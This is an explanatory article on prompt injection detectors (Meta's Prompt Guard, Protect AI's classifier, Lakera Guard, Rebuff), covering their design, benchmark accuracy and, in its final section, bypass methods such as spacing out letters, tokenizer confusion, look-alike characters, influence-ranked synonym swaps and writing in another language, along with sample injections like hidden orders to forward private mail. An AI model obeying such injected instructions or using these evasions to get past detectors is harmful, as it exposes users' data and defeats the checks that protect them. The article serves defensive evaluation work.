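# Prompt injection detectors: Meta Prompt Guard, Protect AI's classifier, Lakera Guard, Rebuff and their bypasses

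## What do prompt injection detectors do, and how are the best-known ones built?

A prompt injection detector is a program that reads text on its way to a large language model and estimates whether the text contains a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents all reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which sentences carry authority. Four of the best-known detectors are Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier from the security company Protect AI, the commercial service Lakera Guard, and Rebuff, an open-source prototype.

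Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, and one from a stranger tells any AI reading it to open its summary with a fact about penguins. The main model, meaning the language model that writes the summary, may well comply. That instruction is harmless, but a message could also tell the model to forward private mail. A detector checks for such instructions before the main model reads the message. The application sends the detector the message's text and gets back a label or a score, then decides whether to pass the message on, drop it, warn the user or log it for review.

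This is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in third-party content. In a direct injection, the person typing to the assistant writes the instruction. Emails and web pages are the obvious sources of indirect injections, but Lakera's product documentation page *Prompt Defense* also includes the output of software tools that an AI agent calls, and the descriptions of those tools. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to override the safety rules built into a model. The categories overlap, since an injected email can contain a jailbreak, and detector makers define the boundary between them differently.

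Two numbers describe how well a detector works: recall, the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector calls an input malicious. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 emails are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9 attacks and about 10 benign emails.

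### From tokens to a score

Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector are both encoder classifiers, small neural networks that turn a whole text into a label in one pass. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical delay of half a second to five seconds for a large generative model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialized one. A developer can therefore run a classifier before every call to the main model without adding much delay.

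The design goes back to *BERT* (2018), which introduced an encoder that uses the words on both sides of a given position. Comparable earlier models processed text in one direction only. The network was first trained to reconstruct the 15% of tokens that had been hidden at random. Developers can then fine-tune it for a particular task, which means training it further on labelled examples.

Microsoft's DeBERTa is a descendant of BERT. BERT represents each input word by a single vector, a list of numbers that mixes the word's content with its position, while DeBERTa keeps separate vectors for the two. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) also replaced the training exercise. One network fills the hidden positions with plausible substitutes, and a second network is trained to classify every token as original or substitute. Detector makers fine-tune the second network.

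When the email assistant submits a message, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token becomes a vector, and layer after layer of the network revises every vector in light of the others, so that "ignore" ends up with a different representation in a remark about a late invoice than in an order to an AI. By the last layer, the marker's vector carries information from the entire text. A small final layer, the classification head, turns that one vector into a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

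$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the logit of label $y$ for the input $x$. With logits of 2 for malicious and −1 for benign, the probability that the input is malicious is about 0.95. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation page lists a score of 0.001 for a two-word greeting and 1.000 for a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions. Real inputs score between these extremes often enough for the choice of threshold to matter.

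Meta's and Protect AI's classifiers can each process at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred English words. An email usually fits, but a contract or a long web page does not. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* truncates the text at 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it unchanged will never scan the rest of a long document. Segmenting makes false alarms more likely. If each of the ten segments in a 5,000-token document has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole document has a chance of nearly 10%. Segmenting can also split an instruction between two segments, unless the developer makes them overlap.

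### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024, with open weights, as a filter for developers to place in front of a language model. It is built on mDeBERTa-v3-base, the multilingual version of DeBERTa, according to its model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). The 86 million parameters in the name exclude another 192 million that store the vectors for its vocabulary, but the model is still small enough to run without a graphics processor. Meta trained it on public datasets of benign web text, ordinary prompts, and known injections and jailbreaks, along with injections Meta had synthesized and material from red-teaming, in which testers attacked earlier versions of the detector.

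Version 1 sorted text into benign, injection and jailbreak, though the last two names are slightly misleading. The jailbreak label covered any explicit attempt to override the model's training or its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The injection label covered instructions that merely seemed out of place. Meta's example is a sentence asking an assistant to recommend one product over all others, which a third party might plant in a website. Injected text that used jailbreak phrasing got the jailbreak label.

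Meta advised developers to apply the labels differently depending on where a text came from. People legitimately give orders to a chatbot, so only the jailbreak label should trigger the filter on user messages. Web pages and emails should rarely contain orders to an AI, so Meta recommended filtering them on both labels. The email assistant would therefore have used the stricter setting on incoming emails, which strangers can write.

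That arrangement lasted less than a year. In April 2025 Meta released Prompt Guard 2, which has only two labels, benign and malicious. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) explains why Meta dropped the injection label: "In practice, we found this objective too broad to be useful." Ordinary email is full of instructions. An email might ask a colleague to send the sales figures by Friday, and an assistant with access to the files might carry out the request. Whether the request is out of place depends on who wrote it, who was meant to read it and what the user asked the assistant to do, but the classifier receives only the text.

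Version 2 therefore labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override instructions that the main model has already received, regardless of whether the text is harmful or likely to succeed. It is not designed to detect an injected instruction that is polite and fits the surrounding text. The penguin request and a request to copy every reply to another address would probably both pass, as long as neither mentions earlier instructions.

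Meta splits injection detection between two components of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents that it uses in its own production systems. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, Prompt Guard 2 screens user input and web content for "direct" injection. "Direct" apparently means openly worded here, rather than typed by the user, since web content comes from third parties. The other component, AlignmentCheck, looks for indirect injection by having a language model audit the agent's reasoning as it works. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as experimental and calls Prompt Guard 2 a "universal jailbreak detector", which fits the classifier better than the word "injection" does.

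The new version comes in two sizes. The 86M model keeps the multilingual base. The 22M model builds on DeBERTa-xsmall, which cuts latency and compute by 75%. It has no multilingual pre-training, so Meta recommends it mainly for English text. Meta also modified the tokenizer to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented words, after a bypass of version 1 that relied on spacing.

### The energy-based penalty

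Prompt Guard 2 also differs in how Meta trained it. A classifier normally learns by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label. Meta added a penalty that it adapted from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They worked on image classifiers, and on a different problem: how to recognize an input that is out-of-distribution, meaning from a different source or of a different kind than the training data. Softmax probabilities are a poor guide here, because a network can give near-certain answers about inputs unlike any it has trained on. Liu and colleagues proposed a quantity called energy instead:

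$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a constant that can be set to 1. Energy is strongly negative whenever at least one logit is large. Ordinary training pushes energy down on familiar inputs, so low energy suggests that an input is familiar. To widen the energy gap between familiar and out-of-distribution examples, Liu and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective, one for high energy on familiar examples and one for low energy on out-of-distribution examples.

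Meta has not published its own formula. It describes "a penalty for large negative energy predictions on benign prompts", and the closest match is the second of those terms, with benign prompts in the role of the out-of-distribution examples. On that reading, the quantity that training minimizes is:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{benign}}\left[\max(0,\; m - E(x))^2\right]$$

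The penalty is zero for a benign prompt whose energy is above the margin $m$, and it grows with the square of the shortfall when the energy is below $m$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose, for illustration, that $m$ is −4 and $T$ is 1. A benign email with logits of 3 for benign and −3 for malicious has an energy of about −3 and gets no penalty, though the classifier is already 99.75% sure of the right answer. If the logits move to 10 and −10, the energy falls to about −10. Cross-entropy falls by only 0.0025, while the penalty, before weighting, rises from 0 to 36. Training therefore stops rewarding ever greater certainty about benign examples, though this limit doesn't apply to malicious ones.

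Meta says the penalty discourages overfitting on the benign training data. Benign text has no common signature, so a plausible explanation is that a network without the penalty learns the quirks of its particular benign datasets and treats them as strong evidence that a text is benign. Benign text from elsewhere lacks those quirks, and its scores may rise to the level of real attacks. With the penalty, extreme scores would have to come from features of attacks. Meta credits the change with raising recall from 21.2% to 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate on its own private test. The drawback is that the detector relies more on resemblance to known injections.

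### Protect AI's classifier

Protect AI's detector resembles Prompt Guard but has a different target. Version 1 dates from November 2023 and version 2 from April 2024. Version 2 fine-tunes the English model DeBERTa-v3-base and returns 0 for benign input or 1 for a detected injection.

Protect AI's training data are easier to trace than Meta's. The company lists 22 public datasets by licence and names several of them, including collections of chatbot instructions and harmless conversations. It added injections it wrote based on research papers, articles, security competitions and feedback from users of LLM Guard, its open-source toolkit. The developers tried more than 20 training configurations before choosing one.

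For version 2 the company built a new dataset devoted solely to English prompt injections. It says plainly that the model does not detect jailbreaks and does not handle other languages. The scope is thus nearly the reverse of Prompt Guard 2's, which covers jailbreaks and, in its larger size, languages other than English. Anyone who compares the two on a mixed collection of attacks is partly measuring which maker's definition the collection happens to follow. (One of Protect AI's training sources is a jailbreak classification dataset, which makes the exclusion look like a deliberate choice of target rather than a lack of data.)

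Protect AI also advises against running the detector on system prompts, because it produces false positives there. A system prompt consists of instructions to a language model, and legitimate instructions can look the same as planted ones. This was also the problem behind the label Meta abandoned.

### Lakera Guard

Lakera Guard is a closed commercial service, so outsiders can examine its inputs and outputs but not its model. An application sends each message to Lakera's servers or to a copy that the customer hosts. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* describes a response that includes a yes-or-no flag. Customers choose which detectors to run and how sensitive they should be, and the service can also look for leaked personal data, offensive content and suspicious links. Unlike open classifiers such as Prompt Guard, which label each string in isolation, Lakera Guard evaluates the latest message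 in the context of the earlier conversation, according to the documentation for Bifrost, a gateway product that connects to the service.

According to Lakera's documentation, Lakera Guard flags text written to override a model's system instructions or safety training, or to manipulate or trick the model into departing from them. It does not flag requests that are merely unwelcome in a given application, such as asking a funeral home's chatbot for jokes. Lakera describes its method only as "a variety of methods" and adds that it fine-tunes its models on customers' use cases and feedback.

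The best-known source of Lakera's attack data is Gandalf, its public online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret password. Lakera uses the game in its threat research, advertising "insights from 100K Gandalf attacks per day" and a proprietary database of tens of millions of attack records. The detector's models are probably trained on the game's data too, but Lakera doesn't state this in its product documentation. The game's data is also biased toward direct attacks on a chatbot to extract a password, which differ from an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice.

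Other claims are supported only by marketing. Lakera calls its threat detection the industry's most accurate, and Techzine reports the company's figure of under 0.5% false positives. Neither claim comes with a test set that others could run. Lakera also says it updates the service's threat intelligence daily, so any outside measurement describes the product as it was at the time of the test.

### Rebuff

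Rebuff instead combines several imperfect checks. Pienaar and Anver introduced it in *Rebuff*, a 2023 guest post for LangChain, which makes tools for building language-model applications. Protect AI's README for the project describes four layers: heuristics, a check by a language model, a search over stored attacks, and canary tokens.

Suppose the email assistant uses Rebuff, and a message arrives with a line asking the assistant to repeat its instructions word for word. Rebuff first applies heuristics, which are simple rules for spotting suspicious text, but the line's phrasing is unusual enough to get past them. Rebuff then asks a separate language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether the message looks like an attack. Suppose the model misses it. The third layer converts the message into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings, and compares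 it with the embeddings of earlier attacks in a database. Nobody has tried this wording before, so the search finds no close match and Rebuff lets the message through.

The fourth layer checks the main model's answer. Before calling the model, Rebuff adds a canary word to the prompt, a random string that should not appear in a normal summary. In this case the attack succeeds, and the model outputs its instructions, including the canary word. Rebuff finds the word in the answer and reports a leak, so the application can withhold the answer. Rebuff also stores the embedding of the offending message in the database, so that if a similarly worded email arrives the next day, the third layer can catch it before it reaches the main model.

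This learning loop is the most original part of the design, but it records only attacks that make the main model repeat the canary in its prompt. If an email gets the assistant to forward a file without quoting its instructions, the canary doesn't leak and nothing is added to the database. Protect AI warns that Rebuff is "still a prototype" and cannot give complete protection.

### Ownership and maintenance in late 2026

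Meta still owns Prompt Guard. In documentation that now lists its newer Muse models alongside Llama, Meta still presents version 2 as the current detector and tells developers to migrate to it. The page for version 1, *Prompt Guard 86M*, is still online, so old tutorials can still lead developers to it.

The security firm Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on July 22 that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI and would integrate Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its commercial AI security platform. The announcement mentions neither the open classifier nor Rebuff. Version 2 of the classifier is still available for download.

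Rebuff is no longer maintained. Protect AI released it under a permissive open-source licence in October 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, says the last release came out in January 2024 and the repository was archived on May 16, 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to August 7, 2024, and still listed the repository as unarchived on May 15, 2025, which is consistent with AppSec Santa's date. The code can still be read, but a team that adopts it now has to maintain it alone.

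Check Point, an Israeli security company, bought Lakera, though some accounts name Cisco as the buyer. Check Point (2025) announced the agreement on September 16, 2025, and Check Point (2026) reported in its annual results that it completed the acquisition in the fourth quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash. The product's name is still changing. A privacy data sheet from Check Point (2026) uses "Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard)", Bifrost uses "Check Point's AI Agent Security", and requests still go by default to an address under Lakera's name.

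## How accurate are they on attacks that were not adapted to them?

Most published tests use fixed attacks, which nobody has revised to get past the detector being tested. Even on these, a detector's score depends heavily on where the test data came from.

In Meta's tests, the first Prompt Guard did best on jailbreaks from the same datasets as its training examples, with 99.9% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate. On an English jailbreak dataset from elsewhere, the figures were 97.5% and 3.9%, and on machine translations of that dataset they were 91.5% and 5.3%. On indirect injections embedded in documents, the kind of attack the email assistant faces, recall fell to 71.4%, with 1.0% false positives, even though Meta counted either of the detector's two attack labels as a detection.

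On the private benchmark that Meta later used to compare the two versions of Prompt Guard, version 1 had a recall of only 21.2% at a 1% false positive rate. Meta reports 97.5% for the larger version 2 model and 88.7% for the smaller one. Meta built the benchmark from datasets it had not used in training, but outsiders can't check how closely the benchmark resembles the training data.

Protect AI's results also fell on new data. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, which describes version 1, gives an accuracy of 99.99% on the developers' evaluation set. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, version 1 scored 94.8% and version 2 scored 95.25%. For version 2, Protect AI also reports 99.74% recall and 91.59% precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious). Together, these figures imply that about half the test prompts were malicious and that the detector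 flagged roughly 9% of the benign ones.

### How a good ranking can hide poor recall

On Meta's private benchmark, version 1 of Prompt Guard had 21.2% recall but an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

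Suppose that 1.6% of benign prompts score higher than 79% of the attacks, and that all other benign prompts score lower than every attack. The chance that a random benign prompt outscores a random attack is then 0.016 × 0.79, or about 0.013, so the AUC is 0.987. To keep false positives at 1%, however, the developer must set the threshold among those few high-scoring benign prompts, above 79% of the attacks, which reduces recall to 21%. Real scores are less tidy, but a small group of badly misjudged benign texts is enough to produce a high AUC with low recall. Meta designed version 2's training penalty to prevent such errors.

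A threshold that works on one dataset can also be useless on another. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of injection detectors, found that the best threshold for Protect AI's detector was 0.002, against a default of 0.5. The paper interprets this as a sign that the detector's scores did not fit the new data, and does not recommend 0.002 as a setting.

### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

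Suppose a company scans a million inputs, of which 1,000 are malicious, a tenth of the proportion in the earlier email example. With 97.5% recall and a 1% false positive rate, its detector catches 975 attacks, misses 25, and raises 9,990 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

Precision figures from test sets with many attacks are therefore misleading. Protect AI's 91.59% precision comes from data that was about half malicious. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on the company's million inputs would be about 1%.

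*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in data from a working product. It started with 1.09 million distinct webpages that a browser agent had visited and that the agent's injection classifier or a set of keyword rules had flagged. Three large language models voted on each page, and only 5.3% of the pages passed the vote as containing a working injection. The keyword rules were deliberately broad and the models may have missed some attacks, but most of the flagged pages were probably harmless.

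### Lakera's benchmark

The best-known comparison of detectors is PINT, the Prompt Injection Test, which Lakera (2024) built and runs. Its 3,007 English inputs include injections, jailbreaks, ordinary chats, public documents and benign texts that resemble attacks. Some injections are embedded in much longer documents. In mid-2024, Lakera Guard scored 98.1%, Protect AI's version 2 scored 91.6% and the first Prompt Guard scored 90.4%.

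When Lakera announced PINT, it promised never to train Lakera Guard directly on the test's inputs. It also keeps the dataset private so that others cannot train on it. But some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database, which includes data from its Gandalf game. If Lakera trains its product on other material from that database, as seems likely, the test favours Lakera Guard even though the company has kept its promise. Lakera also decided what counts as an injection. Lakera Guard's lead on PINT is therefore weak evidence that it is the better product.

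Lakera's ranking of the other detectors is more credible, because Lakera has no obvious stake in their order and lets outsiders request the data. Prompt Guard's score is still hard to compare with the rest, because Lakera counted only Prompt Guard's jailbreak label and treated indirect injection as out of scope.

Newer scores are scarce. As of March 2025, the list did not include Prompt Guard 2, and its latest addition was Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which scored 92.8% in February 2025. An undated Lakera marketing page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, lists Lakera Guard at 97.7%.

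### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Harmless prompts can contain words that are common in injections, such as "ignore" when a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test of such cases called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attack and benign datasets to find trigger words, then had a language model write 339 harmless texts, each with one, two or three of these words, and checked the results by hand.

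Lakera Guard correctly passed 87.6% of the 339 texts, Protect AI's version 2 passed 56.6%, and the first Prompt Guard passed 0.9% (3 texts). On a separate set of attacks, Prompt Guard caught 97.1%, Lakera Guard 53.2% and Protect AI's detector 48.6%. But Prompt Guard also flagged 73% of ordinary benign texts, so its high recall means little here. Li and Liu probably counted its injection label, which Meta advised developers not to apply to user messages. That would explain why the same detector did much better on PINT.

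Version 2, which lacks that label, seems to have largely fixed the problem. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, measured a false positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, according to its documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*.

Li and Liu also trained a detector, first called InjecGuard and later PIGuard, to make fewer such mistakes. They tested a draft version on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged indicated a bias. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added to its training data. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and recall on attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

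Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tested seven complete security tools, including Lakera Guard, Rebuff and Protect AI's LLM Guard, but not standalone classifiers such as Prompt Guard. They used 500 prompts, about three quarters of them malicious, aimed at four imaginary applications, including a translator and a banking chatbot. Lakera Guard caught 50.1% of the attacks with 5.7% false positives, and LLM Guard caught 60.4% with 12.3%. Rebuff caught 84.0%, but it flagged 68% of the benign prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt.

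Palit and Woods then put each application's system prompt in front of the input. Lakera Guard's recall rose to 70.9%, but its false positive rate rose to 14.0%. LLM Guard's recall fell to 56.2% and its false positive rate tripled to 36.3%, which fits Protect AI's warning against scanning system prompts. Rebuff needed three to five minutes per prompt and timed out.

These rates are rough because the test had only 121 benign prompts, 30 of which imitated attack techniques. But they are far above the 0.16% false positive rate on Lakera's marketing page, which lists no test set. Lakera Guard's rate was closer to that figure, at 0.7%, on a public dataset from the company deepset, but Palit and Woods suspect that several vendors had trained on that data. Lakera's figure may be accurate for ordinary traffic, which contains fewer confusing texts, but none of these outside results confirms it.

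### Tool outputs and webpages

Detectors used with AI agents scan different material, such as calendar records, database rows and webpage text. Meta compared detectors on such material using AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents do office-type tasks and encounter injected instructions meant to divert them.

Meta reports "APR @ 3% utility reduction" without defining it on the model card. APR evidently stands for attack prevention rate. If so, Meta set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's success at legitimate tasks by 3%, then measured the share of attacks the detector stopped. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model stopped 81.2%, the smaller one 78.4%, Prompt Guard 1 67.6% and Protect AI's detector 22.2%. This measure is useful because it accounts for the legitimate work that false alarms prevent.

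An independent test supports Meta's ranking of these detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model, so every recorded output was certain to be benign. Liu then planted injections in the environment, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and also used BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

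The table gives part of the results. It shows false positives at the default threshold, and recall at a threshold that produces 1% false positives on the same dataset.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI version 1 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
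| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Protect AI's version 2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, yet its false alarms on tool outputs would have interrupted 69% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a short message confirming a password change. The format of the text seems partly responsible for these false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from another set of AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

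PIGuard has the best score on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks it had not seen, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with unfamiliar ones, so seeing an attack's wording in training was not enough. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on agent-style inputs, and its training data shared no attacks with either benchmark. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench.

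The detectors did even worse on webpages. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises injections until they hijack a web agent. The system adapted the injections to the agent, not to any detector, and the researchers later ran the detectors on saved records of what the agent had seen in its browser. Protect AI's version 2 flagged 89.5% of the records that contained an injection and 98.2% of the 109 clean ones, so its flags were useless for telling them apart. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 3.4% of the injected records and 2.8% of the clean ones, which is little better than flagging at random. Version 1 did somewhat better, with 22.5% and 1.8%. The sample was less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made all 817 injected records by combining 31 browser records with 79 attack texts.

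### What counts as an injection

MUZZLE's injections are often disguised as verification steps or updates to the agent's task. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so its narrow definition of an attack explains part of its failure.

Mozilla.ai's measurements show how much the definition of an injection matters. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97% of the attacks in a dataset from Gandalf, where players often tell the model outright to ignore its instructions. On deepset's dataset, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 0.24. If it raised no false alarms there, it caught about 13% of the injections. The low score may be because deepset labels many texts as injections that Meta would not. That is more likely than the dataset being especially difficult, since Lakera Guard caught 70.7% of its injections in Palit and Woods's test.

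The request for a penguin fact in an email summary is a similar case. BIPIA calls such attacks task-irrelevant because they ask the model for something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught 93% of them, again after training on BIPIA data. The next best detector, the first Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and none of the others for which Liu reported results by attack type caught more than 20%. The injection label that Meta later dropped covered attacks of this kind.

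Protect AI's version 2 also misses many indirect injections. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which tested detectors on data unlike their training data, it caught 8% of them, with 4.2% false positives.

Attackers can also delay an instruction, for example with an email that tells the assistant to forward private mail only once the user says thank you. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,870 such texts and 3,998 benign documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model ranked the attacks above the benign documents fairly well, with an AUC of 0.954, but it caught only 16.5% of the attacks at its default threshold. A threshold set for 1% false positives raised recall to 52.7%. Catching every attack would have required flagging 46% of the benign documents.

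In AgentDojo, an agent carried out the delayed instruction in 34.3% of cases without a defence, 22.7% with Prompt Guard 2, and 7.5% after the researchers retrained the detector on delayed instructions. The low recall on this kind of attack was therefore mainly due to a gap in the training data. The researchers caution that the improvement applies only to attacks like those in the new training data.

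### Injections from live websites

Researchers wrote or generated most of the attacks in these tests, and real attackers may write differently. The BrowseSafe++ benchmark is closer to real conditions. It has 38,675 pairs of webpages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, and 32,187 of the injections come from live websites. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen language models as detectors and trained a small detector of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard, but they did not test Prompt Guard, Protect AI's classifier, Lakera Guard or Rebuff.

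Even strong general models raised many false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the sixteen, about 0.91, but flagged 14% to 15% of the benign pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of them but had a lower F1, about 0.85. BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 between 0.93 and 0.98 with 1.4% to 7.4% false positives, depending on whether it read a page as HTML or in a simplified text format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

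However, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on other pages from the same benchmark, so its lead may shrink on other data, as PIGuard's did. The benchmark may also overstate the accuracy of detectors in general, because it leaves out injections that its filters missed. It included a live page only if the browser agent's classifier or keyword rules flagged the page and it then received at least four of six votes from language models.

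Models also obeyed injections they could recognize. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded, however. In a separate test on 1,024 tasks, the original injections achieved their goals against seven agents in 0.5% to 4.0% of cases.

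## How have they been bypassed?

An attacker whose first injection fails can rewrite it and try again. The new version has to get past the detector and still make the main model follow the injected instruction. Many studies measure only whether it gets past the detector, which is called evasion. They may overstate the danger, because a change that gets an injection past the detector can also garble the instruction for the main model.

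### Text that the detector and the main model read differently

The best-known bypass dates from July 2024, the month Meta released the first Prompt Guard. Meta had made it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a general-purpose model. Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, compared the two models' initial vectors for each token. Fine-tuning had changed the vectors of some words, such as "poem" and "news", more than most, but had barely changed those of single letters.

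An attacker can bypass Prompt Guard by putting spaces between the letters of a prompt and removing the punctuation, so that the detector receives single letters instead of words. According to Cisco, Prompt Guard flagged all 450 harmful prompts in their original form but only one after this change.

The letter vectors are probably only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which would have to recombine the letters into words. Meta's training data may have contained few attacks with spaces between the letters.

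The initial 100% score overstates how well the detector recognized injections. The prompts comprised 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, but the article's example of a detected injection is a plain request for bomb-making instructions. That request is harmful but doesn't try to override any instructions, and version 1 labeled many texts as injections that were not attacks. The drop is still striking because only the spacing and punctuation had changed.

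Robust Intelligence did not demonstrate a complete attack. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude could decode an injection with spaces between its letters but refused to follow it. A main model less prone to refusing might have followed it. The OECD's AI incident monitor classes the flaw as a hazard with no reported harm (*Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, 2024).

According to Cisco, Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it. The documentation for a DragonHPC software library, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*, describes one repair, a function that removes spaces that break up larger tokens before the text reaches the detector. This step runs outside the model, so it protects only the developers who include it. In Prompt Guard 2, Meta moved the defence into the tokenizer.

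About a month after that release, *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) showed that some attacks could still evade Prompt Guard 2 because its new tokenizer split them into misleading pieces. Chester did not measure how often this worked or how reliably main models obeyed the altered text. The same year, the security company HiddenLayer reported that small spelling changes can mislead classifiers that use certain other tokenizers, an attack it called TokenBreak.

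A similar gap can arise when a detector handles a language less well than the model it protects. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025) reports that the security team at Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, bypassed LlamaFirewall in 2025, partly by writing in Turkish. LlamaFirewall is the Meta toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2.

### Reliance on particular words and characters

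Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on altered versions of 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks. Some alterations changed characters, such as by swapping letters for look-alikes, and others replaced influential words with synonyms. The table shows how often the altered injections evaded three of the detectors.

| Detector | Character changes (average) | Word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
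| Prompt Guard 1 | 70% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 20% | 68% |

Protect AI's version 2 resisted character changes much better than Prompt Guard but was far easier to evade with different words, so it seems to rely heavily on particular vocabulary. Prompt Guard's 2.8% is low, but this version also flagged 73% of benign texts in Li and Liu's test, and a detector that flags most ordinary sentences will usually flag a reworded attack too.

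Another test found that Protect AI's version 2 handles disguised characters well. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) ran LLM Guard, the toolkit that contains the classifier, on 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt, nearly half of which used look-alike characters. LLM Guard caught 99.9% of the attacks but also flagged 12.7% of benign prompts. Gakh and Bahsi used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Hackett and colleagues chose word substitutions for their effect on a detector.

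An attacker needs to know which words most influence the detector's score to choose substitutions well. Anyone can measure this on an open detector. Hackett and colleagues found that ranking words by their influence on an open detector also improved attacks on a closed one, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives only partial protection if other detectors have learned similar patterns.

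These figures measure only evasion. A substituted word can weaken an instruction or change its meaning, and Hackett and colleagues say the effect on the main model needs more measurement.

Developers can undo many character changes by converting text to a standard form before scanning it. This doesn't undo word substitutions, because the replacements are ordinary words.

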